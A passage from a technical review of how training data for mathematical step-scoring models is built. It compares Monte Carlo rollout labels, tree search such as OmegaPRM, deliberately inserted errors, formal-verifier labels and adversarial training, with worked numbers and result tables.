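A stronger generator raises the success rate of rollouts from correct prefixes above 8%, but if it is also good at correcting itself, it raises the rate from flawed prefixes too. At a recovery rate of 25%, the scorer gives a faulty step a score close to 0.90. Hard problems therefore need labels from something that examines the step itself, such as a person, a capable judge or, where the mathematics can be formalized, a proof checker.

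A team can check whether Monte Carlo labels are good enough for a new kind of problem by comparing them with human labels on a small sample before running rollouts on the rest. If the two sets of labels agree about 65% of the time, 300 human-labelled steps are enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points.

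## Does tree search reach reasoning that ordinary sampling rarely produces?

A generator that starts every solution from the problem statement writes the same common prefixes repeatedly and others only rarely. Tree search can make some of the rare prefixes much more frequent in the data, but the generator still writes every branch, so search changes how often prefixes appear far more than it changes which ones can appear.

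### How OmegaPRM chooses where to search next

OmegaPRM, which finds first errors by binary search, keeps its rollouts in a tree. Each node is a prefix. With it, Luo and colleagues store its rollouts, the share of them that reach the right answer, and the number of times the search has chosen it. For each problem, the method repeats three operations:

1. It picks a stored rollout with a wrong final answer.
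2. It locates the first error in that rollout, sampling eight new rollouts from each point it tests.
3. It adds the tested prefixes before the error to the tree, along with their rollouts, and updates the counts.

Later searches can start from any of these prefixes, so one problem yields many examples that share an opening and go wrong in different places. The process ends after 100 searches or when no candidates remain.

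Two quantities decide which rollout comes next. The first is a value for rollout r from prefix s,

$$Q(s,r) = 0.5^{\,1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot 0.9^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/500},$$

where MC(s) is the share of rollouts from s that succeed and len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens. The first factor is near 1 if almost every rollout from the prefix succeeds and near 0.5 if almost every one fails. The value is therefore highest for a short wrong rollout from a prefix where the generator usually gets the answer right.

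Luo and colleagues took this idea from Lightman and colleagues' use of convincing wrong answers, but OmegaPRM's value doesn't depend on a scorer. The scorer may already catch mistakes that the generator usually avoids.

The second quantity is a bonus for prefixes that the search has rarely chosen,

$$U(s) = 0.125\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i N(s_i)}}{1+N(s)},$$

where N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen s and the sum runs over all prefixes. OmegaPRM adds the value and the bonus and picks the rollout with the highest total. Suppose it has made 64 choices so far, and two wrong rollouts of 500 tokens each are available.

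| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Times chosen | 9 | 1 |
| Value | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Bonus | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.93 | 1.04 |

The search chooses prefix B because of its bonus, although prefix A has the higher value. Once the search has chosen B a second time, B's bonus drops to 0.34 and its total to 0.87, so the search would choose A next.

Luo and colleagues describe the rule as favouring rarely chosen prefixes at first and high values later, but the search keeps adding new prefixes. If their counts start at zero, the bonus for an unchosen prefix grows from 0.125 after one search to 1 after 64 searches. From then on, a new prefix ranks above any prefix already chosen, provided the rollouts are equally long.

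The bonus spreads the search over the tree, but the count behind it includes only the search's own choices. Before the search has picked either one, a prefix that begins half of all ordinary solutions gets the same full bonus as a very unusual prefix.

### What branching buys

Suppose a prefix occurs in 1 of 1,000 solutions, and the generator makes a particular error right after it 5% of the time. Plain sampling then needs, on average, 1/(0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000 solutions to produce one example of the error. Once the prefix is in the tree, it takes an average of 20 continuations. Collecting 100 examples therefore takes about 2 million solutions with plain sampling, while branching takes about 1,000 solutions to find the prefix once and 2,000 continuations from it.

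All 100 examples come from the same prefix of the same problem, so they are less useful than 100 examples from different problems. If the scorer also misjudges similar errors elsewhere, the team has to find suitable prefixes for those too.

Branching can also help find the prefix. If the prefix requires three successive choices, and the generator makes each one 10% of the time, about one in 1,000 full solutions will contain it. A search that saves each partial success needs about ten samples per choice, or 30 in total. In general, reaching a prefix that requires m successive choices, each with probability p, takes about 1/pᵐ full samples without branching but only about m/p samples with it.

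That saving requires the search to keep the right branch at each stage. If it cannot tell which of ten branches leads to the rare prefix, it must explore the others too, and most of the saving disappears. OmegaPRM's value steers the search towards prefixes from which the generator tends to succeed, which may not be the ones missing from a scorer's training data.

Branching also doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to find a single rare step from its prefix. If the generator writes that step once in a billion attempts, a search that already holds the prefix still needs about a billion samples. Search can therefore extend the support to unusual combinations of steps that no ordinary sample pool of practical size would contain, but it can't supply a step that the generator practically never writes in any context the search reaches. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) draws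 a similar conclusion from earlier work, stating that labels from tree search don't generalise beyond the model that supplied the samples.

### Prefixes that never grow branches

OmegaPRM branches only from prefixes whose rollouts sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. If the generator never solves a problem, every rollout from the problem statement fails, so OmegaPRM builds no tree. The same rule excludes most prefixes that contain a mistake, so the tree adds little reasoning that follows an error.

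The rule also discards prefixes from which every rollout succeeds, since there is no wrong answer to search. This makes the search more likely to miss rare errors on otherwise easy paths. In the example above, if the 5% error is the only one possible, all eight rollouts succeed 66% of the time, and the search drops the prefix without having seen the error. If the only possible error instead occurs in 1% of rollouts, the search drops the prefix 92% of the time.

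*SEER* (2025) suggests how much such a rule can exclude, though in code generation rather than mathematics. In its tree search with a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model, 29.5% of the samples had only correct paths and 11.8% had only incorrect ones. OmegaPRM's rule would exclude both groups, about 41% of the samples. After the search, SEER perturbs and refines the collected paths to make them more diverse. *Dyve* (2025), another method for training verifiers, uses OmegaPRM's rule unchanged, so it also excludes samples whose paths are all correct or all incorrect.

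### The 1.5 million labels and what they improved

With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues produced 200,000 examples by running rollouts from every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM. They trained on a random tenth of the OmegaPRM examples, about 1.5 million labels. Many examples share most of their text, so the 75-fold increase doesn't mean the data covers 75 times as many kinds of reasoning. Binary search alone accounts for a factor of about four, and the paper doesn't break down the rest.

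To test the scorer, Luo and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, added up the scores of the solutions that gave the same answer, and chose the answer with the highest total. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. MATH500 is the set of 500 held-out MATH problems.

| Method | Gemini Pro, MATH500 | Gemini Pro, GSM8K | Gemma 2 27B, MATH500 | Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
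| One solution | 51 | 86.4 | 42.3 | 74.0 |
| Unweighted vote | 67.2 | 92.7 | 54.7 | 90.6 |
| Vote weighted by a scorer trained on: | | | | |
| Rollouts from every step | 67.2 | 91.8 | 55.2 | 91.4 |
| PRM800K | 67.6 | 92.9 | 57.2 | 91.7 |
| OmegaPRM data | 69.4 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 92.2 |

Most of Gemini Pro's headline gain on MATH500, from 51% to 69.4%, comes from voting. An unweighted vote reaches 67.2%, and the scorer adds 2.2 points, or 11 problems.

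The row for rollouts from every step comes closest to isolating the effect of tree search, because the same Gemini model generated that data. OmegaPRM beats it by 0.8 to 3 points. But the tree produces many more examples for the same computation, so the advantage may come from quantity rather than from unusual prefixes. Luo and colleagues report accuracy, efficiency and the lengths of solutions and steps, but not how many of the prefixes in their trees ordinary sampling would have missed.

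Tree-search labels are still in use. For example, *KV-PRM* (2026) trains a scorer on them for systems in which several language-model agents work on a problem together.

### Adaptive search

OmegaPRM runs eight rollouts from every prefix it tests. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with six and adds more, up to 32, while the estimated success rate remains uncertain. In its data, prefixes with success rates between 40% and 60% got 20 rollouts on average, while those below 20% or above 80% got about seven.

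To decide when to stop, they sort the rollouts into three clusters by length and by the generator's confidence. The final estimate weights each cluster's success rate by its size. If cluster j has n_j rollouts, s_j of them successful, and n is the total, this gives

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{s_j}{n_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j,$$

which is the ordinary share of successful rollouts. The clusters therefore affect how many rollouts a prefix gets, but not how its label is computed from them. Extra rollouts make a label more precise without adding a new kind of prefix.

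Ma and colleagues' other change does affect which prefixes enter the data. They choose the next branch by (1 − w)Q + wU, where Q is a value like OmegaPRM's, U is a bonus for rarely chosen branches, and the weight w = e^(−t/T) shrinks as the iteration count t rises. The bonus has all the weight at the start, 37% when t = T, and 5% when t = 3T. So this search concentrates more on promising branches over time, whereas OmegaPRM's bonus for a new prefix keeps growing. Ma and colleagues don't compare the two schedules experimentally or test either of their changes separately.

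When choosing among four candidates, a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on the paper's data beat the next-best scorer by 0.6 to 3.3 points on MATH500, across four generators. However, according to the paper, the training problems came from MATH500 and GSM8K, so the scorer may have trained on the test problems. On OlympiadBench, which the paper doesn't list as a source of training problems, the difference ranged from −0.3 to 3.2 points. That is better evidence that the data is useful, although the scorers compared also differed in their generators and labels.

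The paper comes closest to measuring novelty when it compares solution lengths. Solutions in the new dataset average 11 steps, compared with 6 or 7 in PRM800K and the Math-Shepherd data, and each step is longer. Ma and colleagues suggest that their search captures complex reasoning that a fixed budget would miss. But a different generator or a different rule for dividing solutions into steps could produce the same difference, and a long solution can consist entirely of common steps.

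*MILES* (2026) tested the selection rule directly, though it collected data to train a model that picks helpful instructions from a memory, not to train a step scorer. Replacing the rule with random choice left final performance largely unchanged on two years of AIME problems. The rule did produce a higher share of correct answers, which makes the data cleaner for this application but doesn't give a step scorer the examples of rare errors it may lack.

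### Branching where the generator is uncertain

Instead of choosing among stored prefixes, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More Bang for the Buck*, branch in the middle of a sentence wherever the generator is unsure of the next token (a word or part of a word). They measure this by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v P_v \log P_v,$$

where P_v is the probability of token v. If H is above 1.0, their method, EDU, follows each of the two most likely tokens. Everywhere else it takes the single most likely token. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.10, with natural logarithms, and cause a branch. A 95% token and a 5% alternative have an entropy of 0.20 and don't.

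This form of search makes some rare reasoning more common, because at each branch the second choice gets a continuation even if the generator would rarely choose it. But it also excludes some reasoning that ordinary sampling would produce where the generator is confident. If the generator makes the 5% error in the earlier example by choosing one unlikely token, and is otherwise confident, the error can never enter the tree, although ordinary sampling would produce it in about 1 of 20 continuations.

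Cao and colleagues tested a version that samples at random between branches. They also applied the Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM methods to the same problems and base models, so their comparison is more controlled than most. The table shows the percentage of the time each scorer chose a right answer from 64 candidates.

| Training data | 7B scorer, MATH | 7B scorer, OlympiadBench | 72B scorer, MATH | 72B scorer, OlympiadBench |
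|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd method | 46.2 | 13.9 | 60.4 | 24.7 |
| OmegaPRM | 47.6 | 16.9 | 61.4 | 24.4 |
| EDU, random between branches | 50.1 | 19.1 | 60.3 | 24.1 |
| EDU, most likely token between branches | 50.6 | 19.4 | 64.7 | 30.2 |

OmegaPRM's tree had a small advantage over the Math-Shepherd method with the smaller scorer and almost none with the larger one. Random sampling between branches made the larger scorer worse by 4 to 6 points. Cao and colleagues attribute the drop to added noise, which suggests that more variety doesn't always improve training data.

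The results were different for the smaller scorers when they judged whether whole MATH solutions were correct. F1 was 0.23 for EDU without random sampling and 0.30 for OmegaPRM, but 0.69 for EDU with random sampling and 0.66 for Math-Shepherd. This F1 doesn't require the scorer to locate an error, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench F1. Cao and colleagues attribute the results to the small models' difficulty with unbalanced labels. The ranking of these methods depends on both the test and the size of the scorer.

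Cao and colleagues also recorded where the branches occurred when they used EDU to solve test problems. Many were near the very start of the solution, and the most frequent branching words included "then", "if", "thus" and "so". They regard these words as turning points in the argument. Some of the branches may instead be two ways of phrasing the same step, and the experiments don't distinguish these from turning points.

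### New wording and new reasoning

*Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) argues that branching at random, at high-entropy points or at fixed lengths explores too little variety. One cause may be the way tree search counts visits. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows three branches from a real search tree. The first two solve the problem with the same substitution, worded differently, and the third uses a product identity. The search had visited the first branch eight times and the others once each. A standard count therefore gives the second and third branches the same exploration bonus, although only the third contains a new idea.

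They also prove that this waste grows with the number of rewordings. In a simplified setting where every inferior approach has m equivalent versions, a search that counts the versions separately loses about m times as much reward in the long run as one that pools their counts.

Their remedy is to estimate how familiar a branch is from the generator's internal representation of it. Each time a representation occurs, they train a small network to predict a new random list of +1s and −1s from it. After n occurrences, the network's best prediction is the average of the n lists, and the mean square of that average is about 1/n. A small output therefore indicates a familiar branch. Branches with similar representations get similar outputs, so visiting one also lowers the bonus for the others.

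Using this estimate instead of visit counts while solving problems raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.71 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. The same change might help OmegaPRM direct its bonus toward unfamiliar reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a step scorer. Their estimate also measures how familiar a branch is relative to the search so far, and a branch that is new to the search can still be common in ordinary solutions.

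Claims about coverage often rest on accuracy alone. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) use tree search to train a generator by reinforcement learning, arguing that a limited number of ordinary rollouts often misses critical reasoning paths. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, which they report as the best result for its size. Better training signals on familiar paths could also raise accuracy, so this result isn't direct evidence that the search found paths that ordinary rollouts miss.

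### Search guided by a scorer, and repeated rounds

In some earlier systems, a scorer guides the tree search. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes an early example, *ReST-MCTS\** (2024), in which a learned model rates unfinished solutions and the search uses these ratings to find good reasoning for later training.

Guiding the search with a scorer is a risky way to fill that scorer's own gaps. If the scorer gives a low score to an unusual but correct step, the search samples few continuations from it, and the next training set again contains little of that reasoning. The problem is probably worse later in a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a scorer's reliability fell as the reasoning got longer, and that searches guided by it did no better than best-of-N despite using much more compute. OmegaPRM avoids this circularity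 by relying on rollouts and known answers.

*rStar-Math* (2025) alternated tree search with retraining, so that an improved generator and an improved scorer built each new set of trees. Like *ReST-MCTS\**, it is known mainly for gains in accuracy. Repeated rounds can extend the support, because a retrained generator may solve problems that the earlier one never solved and write steps that the earlier one almost never wrote. These new steps come from the change of generator, and a team could get some of them without search by sampling from a different model.

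## Do deliberately inserted errors stand in for the errors models make?

Inserting errors deliberately can supply steps that the generator almost never writes, which tree search can't do. Inserted errors are also easy to label, since whoever inserts an error knows where it is. But the method works only if a scorer trained on inserted errors also catches natural ones, the mistakes that a generator makes while trying to solve a problem. In mathematics, the evidence that it does is weak.

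### How to make a wrong step

The simplest way to insert an error is to ask a language model to write one. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-70B correct solutions to multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and biology, and asked it to replace one step with a plausible wrong one. They defined five types of error: contradicting an earlier step, adding something irrelevant, stating a false fact, making a false assumption about the question, and misreading the information in it. Each prompt listed two types chosen at random, so the model couldn't always use the same one. The model wrote 73,829 steps that were meant to be wrong. The prompt also asked it to explain the flaw, but the procedure has no independent check that the new step is wrong.

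Formal logic allows such a check, because a program called a prover can test whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) build a correct chain of logical steps and corrupt one step in a way that fits the rule used there. The prover then recomputes every later step from the corrupted conclusion. Here is a small invented example in which we know that Ana is on duty.

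| Step | Rule | Correct chain | Corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly one of Ana and Ben is on duty. | Ben is off duty. | Ben is on duty. |
| 2 | Exactly one of Ben and Cara is on duty. | Cara is on duty. | Cara is off duty. |
| 3 | The clinic opens if Cara is on duty, and only then. | The clinic opens. | The clinic stays shut. |

The corrupted first step treats "exactly one" as "both or neither". The method would discard the example if the prover could derive "Ben is on duty" from the original facts. The prover can't, so step 1 is certainly the first error. Steps 2 and 3 apply their rules correctly to a false premise. Finally, the method turns both chains into ordinary English with the same names and background story.

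If only step 1 had changed, the solution would contradict itself in step 2. A scorer that sees only the prefix and the current step couldn't detect this when scoring step 1. But Chi and Wang also label every step after the error as wrong and train on those labels. If the later steps weren't recomputed, many of them would be correct statements labeled as wrong.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, avoid writing new text altogether. Their method, PRISM, takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step. In the algebra example from the introduction, the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 should lead to 5x = 2(3x − 7). PRISM could pair this step with "So x = 14" from the end of a correct solution and train the scorer to prefer the first. The loss for a pair is

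$$-\log \sigma(r^{+}-r^{-}),$$

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred step and the other one, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, the loss is 0.67, and widening the gap to 0.5 lowers it to 0.47. Agrawal and colleagues made about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's existing labels. Adding steps used too early raised the total to about 220,000, with no new human labels.

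### True steps with negative labels

The premature step "So x = 14" is true and follows from the equation before it, although the reader has to do the algebra. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that such a step may be correct on its own, but count it as an invalid continuation because it comes too soon. A scorer trained this way learns to penalise gaps in the argument. That may be useful for grading proofs, but a strong generator often skips routine algebra, so the scorer could reject correct work.

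Some of Chi and Wang's 11 error types have the same problem. In 5.9% of their 20,000 training examples, the "error" is a valid step that repeats an earlier one. In another 4.3%, the chain uses a fact before establishing it. In a printed example of this second kind, a story about a baker, the corrupted chain leaves out one step, but every later conclusion matches the correct chain. The training procedure still labels all of those later steps as wrong.

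Most of the other types are clearly errors, but they are not very varied. About 54% of the examples confuse one logical connective with another, such as "or" with "and", or "exactly one" with "at least one". A generator doing algebra probably makes few mistakes of that kind. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their predefined templates limit variety and may miss many of the errors in open-ended reasoning. A template also keeps producing the same errors after the scorer has learned to catch them, whereas an adversary trained to fool the scorer can change its errors.

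### What training on inserted errors achieved

Zeng and colleagues found no significant improvement from adding the rewritten steps, so they trained their final scorer without them. One comparison in their appendix suggests that the steps helped somewhat in subjects far from mathematics, when the scorer weighted a vote among candidate answers. A shortage of wrong steps was evidently not limiting the scorer. A model acting as judge had already found a naturally occurring wrong step in 47,163 of the 84,098 training solutions, and the rewritten steps would have more than doubled the number of wrong steps.

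Chi and Wang report better results on logic. They sampled eight candidate solutions per problem on seven benchmarks, then scored them with their trained scorer and with the same base model without this training. The trained scorer raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

These gains look smaller beside other ways of choosing an answer. A Qwen scorer adapted to mathematics without any of the new data averaged 61.0%. For Llama, the paper's figures for majority voting, which picks the most common answer, contain a mistake. On one benchmark, the vote's reported accuracy is higher than the share of problems where at least one of the eight candidates is correct, which is impossible. On the other six benchmarks, the trained scorer and the vote both average roughly 59%, about half a point apart. With Qwen, the trained scorer clearly beats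 the vote, 61.5% to 54.0%.

On ProcessBench, whose errors are natural, Llama's F1 rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Some of the initial rise may come from learning the task format. The gain between 5,000 and 20,000 examples is more encouraging, especially on OlympiadBench problems, where F1 rose from 4.1 to 18.6. None of the training examples contained mathematics. Still, 19.2 is very low. The PRM800K-trained scorer that Zhang and colleagues tested reached 56.5, although it started from a base model specialised in mathematics.

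PRISM started from a much stronger scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On PRMBench, whose errors are inserted, training reduced the share of wrong steps the scorer accepted from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. The early steps helped little by themselves. When Agrawal and colleagues trained on the enlarged data with an ordinary loss, the scorer still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps. It accepted about 61% when they used the pairwise loss without the early steps.

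They argue that accepting wrong work does more harm than rejecting correct work. Suppose a scorer only accepts or rejects whole solutions, and best-of-N picks one of those it accepts. If a share p of the candidates is right, and the scorer accepts every right one and a share α of the wrong ones, then with many candidates the chance of picking a right one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, this is 68%, and sampling more candidates can't raise it. Halving α to 0.1 raises the figure to 81%. If the scorer instead rejects some right solutions but accepts no wrong ones, sampling more candidates eventually makes up for this, though a very hard problem may need an impractical number of them.

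The improvement did not carry over to natural errors on ProcessBench, where PRISM became stricter without getting better at telling errors from correct work. On OlympiadBench problems, it located the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but passed 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%. Its F1 on these problems fell from 66.7 to 64.8, and its average F1 over all four sources fell by about a point.

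A stricter scorer can still be useful. Agrawal and colleagues report higher accuracy in best-of-N and beam search, including when the generator was a Llama model rather than one of the Qwen models the scorer came from. A 1.5-billion-parameter generator trained with the stricter scorer as its reward reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when trained with the original scorer. On OlympiadBench its accuracy was slightly lower, at 4.0% compared with 5.0%.

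### What can give an edit away

A common objection is that inserted errors don't look like real ones, so a scorer may learn to recognise the editing instead of the mistake. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call errors made by altering solutions "artificial and unnatural". Agrawal and colleagues warn that synthetic changes can leave superficial traces that the model can exploit, which is one reason they reuse existing steps.

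VersaPRM's data may contain a trace of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the original solutions, but the much larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote the inserted errors. If the two models phrase things differently, a scorer could reject the inserted steps by recognising the larger model's style. It would then fit this part of its training data well without learning anything about reasoning. Zeng and colleagues didn't test for this, so we don't know whether it contributed to their disappointing result.

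A fairly easy safeguard would be to have the model that inserts errors also rewrite some correct steps without changing their meaning, and to keep the positive labels on those steps. A step's style would then be a much weaker clue to its label. Chi and Wang's method has a similar protection, because it translates correct and corrupted chains into English in the same way. PRISM's steps all come from the original solutions, so they have no second author. But a step used too early may mention a quantity that the solution hasn't introduced yet, and a scorer could learn to detect that instead of checking the mathematics.

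Inserted errors can also be too obvious. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, first asked language models for realistic mistakes. The models often labelled their mistakes as mistakes or produced implausible ones. Careful examples in the prompt might have solved this, but the researchers instead wrote rules to generate the errors. The rules reproduced nearly all of the errors they were meant to imitate, so the study is an unusually good test of whether realism is enough.

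### Matching a model's errors without teaching it to notice them

Wu and colleagues trained three small generators, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to correct their own errors in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. Of the training solutions, 80% were correct and 20% contained one to four inserted errors. In one example, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252, and the inserted error gives 106,252. The next line is an admission of the mistake, and the correct step follows. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

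For multiplication, the researchers studied the mistakes that models made after ordinary training and wrote six rules to imitate them, such as adding a carry by mistake or changing one digit. They then collected 100 solutions with natural errors from each model, cut each solution off just before its first error, and used the rules to generate 10,000 errors at that point. For 95% to 99% of the solutions, these included the model's own wrong step, character for character. For about 70% of Qwen's solutions, the rules produced that step with a probability above 15%.

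Training on these errors raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not rise for Gemma. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. The error was either inserted or a natural one made by the same base model after ordinary training. The table shows how often the models recognised the error.

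| Model and task | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The results for correction were even worse. On multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct natural errors, it repeated the same wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues considered whether checking a multiplication step is just as hard as doing it. They included Sudoku partly because checking a move against the rules is much easier than finding one. The failure persisted in Sudoku, so they attribute it to a mismatch between inserted errors and natural errors, which depend on context.

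The rules reproduce nearly every natural error, so the mismatch probably comes from where the errors occur. The rules placed errors at random, while a model makes its own errors at the steps it finds difficult. After ordinary training, Qwen solved 92% of the multiplications. Each takes about seven steps, so it got roughly 1% of steps wrong. About 99% of randomly placed errors would therefore fall on steps that Qwen could do correctly, where it can detect a mistake by comparing the step with what it would have written. This check fails on the remaining 1%, because Qwen would have written the same wrong answer.

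The insertion method could therefore have produced the natural errors, but the training data contained few errors at the points where the model was likely to go wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen, which made few errors on multiplication, also recognised most of them. The difficulty of each check probably matters too.

These experiments used very small models and tasks, and they tested self-correction, which requires more than scoring. A self-correcting model has to recognize an error in its own work and then write something better, while a scorer only has to recognize the error, often in another model's work. But recognition, the part of self-correction most like scoring, fell by more than 60 percentage points in two of the three cases in the table. Developers often build a scorer from the same model family as the generator. Such a scorer may accept the same wrong steps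 the generator does, and errors inserted at random would do little to change that.

Inserting errors only where the generator is known to fail might work better. But a team that knows where the generator fails could collect its natural errors instead, if it can label them reliably. Wu and colleagues make the same point and suggest a well-trained step scorer as one possible labeller.

Errors that people insert may transfer better. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a code-reviewing model trained partly on bugs that contractors had deliberately put into code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. This is encouraging, but experienced programmers can choose subtle and varied bugs, and the training also used human judgements of the reviews. The result is weak evidence about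 whether inserting errors by a fixed list of rules would work, or whether either approach would work for mathematics.

### Errors with labels from formal tools

Kamoi and colleagues kept natural errors and used formal tools to label them. Their method, FoVer, has Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B solve logic problems and write machine-checkable proofs about grade-school arithmetic. Z3 then checks each logical step, and Isabelle checks the proofs. Suppose a model concludes C from B and the rule "if A then B". Z3 looks for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. B can be true while C is false, so the step gets a negative label, without the need for rollouts or a judge.

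The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Kamoi and colleagues trained scorers on it and tested them on ordinary written solutions from ProcessBench. They measured how often a scorer ranks a correct step above a wrong one, where 50% is chance. Training raised this rate from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. Learning to detect errors in formal symbols therefore transfers to mathematics in words, at least for models with no previous training as scorers.

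The gains in choosing answers were much smaller. With seven candidates per problem, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% for Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% for Qwen. On three reasoning tasks unlike the training data, it rose by 6 points for Llama but only 1 point for Qwen. Using 10,000 training steps worked about as well as using all 40,000, so the scorer may be learning a general way to check steps rather than many separate kinds of error.

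That habit can be too strict. In one solution, Llama rounded 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between 4.2 and that value. The rounding didn't change the answer, but the trained scorer lowered its score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68. Harmless approximations like this are common in ordinary mathematical writing, though a formal proof doesn't allow them.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) takes its errors from planning problems, such as rearranging stacked blocks or moving cargo between places. At each point, a program tries several random actions and grades them using a planner that can find an optimal solution. An impossible action, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, scores 0. An action that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, one that has to be undone scores 0.5, a valid but inefficient one scores 0.75, and an optimal one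 scores 1. The program then takes an optimal action and repeats the process. This method produced almost a million labelled steps from eleven kinds of problem, without sampling from a language model.

These random actions are no more natural than inserted errors. They also always follow a perfect sequence of actions, so the data contains no reasoning that continues after a mistake. Because fixed templates turn the actions into sentences, Pisano and Navigli mixed the data with ordinary mathematical solutions.

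The table shows average F1 for 7-billion-parameter scorers without and with the planning data. On MR-Ben, as on ProcessBench, the task is to find the first error in a solution. The MR-Ben figures here cover biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

| Other training data | ProcessBench, without | ProcessBench, with | MR-Ben, without | MR-Ben, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
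| PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Data behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 73.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |

In mathematics, the planning data helped most where the existing labels were worst. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels had accepted almost everything. On OlympiadBench, adding the planning data raised the share of errors it located from 7.3% to 19.2% and lowered the share of correct solutions it passed from 95.9% to 81.1%. The planning data's exact labels probably made the scorer stricter in general. The experiment did not include a comparison with an equal amount of extra mathematical data, so part of the gain may come from more training.

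Planning data improved the strongest scorer by 3.6 points in the other subjects, which its original training had not covered, but by almost nothing in mathematics. Its F1 on the artificial errors in planning problems rose from 30.7 to 91.2, and from 17.3 to 90.3 on one kind of problem that Pisano and Navigli had kept out of training. So a scorer can become very good at finding artificial errors, even in a type of problem it wasn't trained on, while its ability to find natural errors in mathematics hardly changes.

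## Can a model trained to fool the scorer find errors that nobody listed?

Unlike a fixed list of error types, a model trained to fool the scorer can change its errors as the scorer improves, because training rewards it for wrong steps that the current scorer accepts. But each new step still needs a label, and the labeling method limits which errors the model can find.

### One round of the game

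Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train an adversary and a step scorer against each other. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B, and the correct steps come from the reference solutions in MATH. On the algebra problem from the introduction, one round of their method, APRM, could go like this:

1. The adversary receives the correct step 5x = 6x − 14 and rewrites it as 5x = 6x − 7.
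2. A program compares the new step with the original and labels it wrong.
3. The scorer reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and gives its own verdict.
4. Both models receive a reward that depends on the label and the verdict.

| Program's label | Scorer's verdict | Adversary's reward | Scorer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
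| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Reinforcement learning updates either the scorer or the adversary five times while the other stays fixed, and then they swap. Half of the solution steps used to train the scorer are correct ones from the reference solutions. The other half are errors from the current adversary and earlier versions of it, so that the scorer keeps catching old errors as it learns to catch new ones.

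These rewards can discourage subtle errors. If a share w of the adversary's steps are wrong and a share f of those fool the scorer, the adversary's average reward is wf − (1 − w). With w = 0.9 and f = 0.2, that is 0.08. Suppose subtler errors raise f to 0.5, but more of the rewritten steps are correct, so w falls to 0.7. The adversary now fools the scorer in 35% of attempts instead of 18%, yet its average reward falls to 0.05.

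### From a miscount to a wrong average

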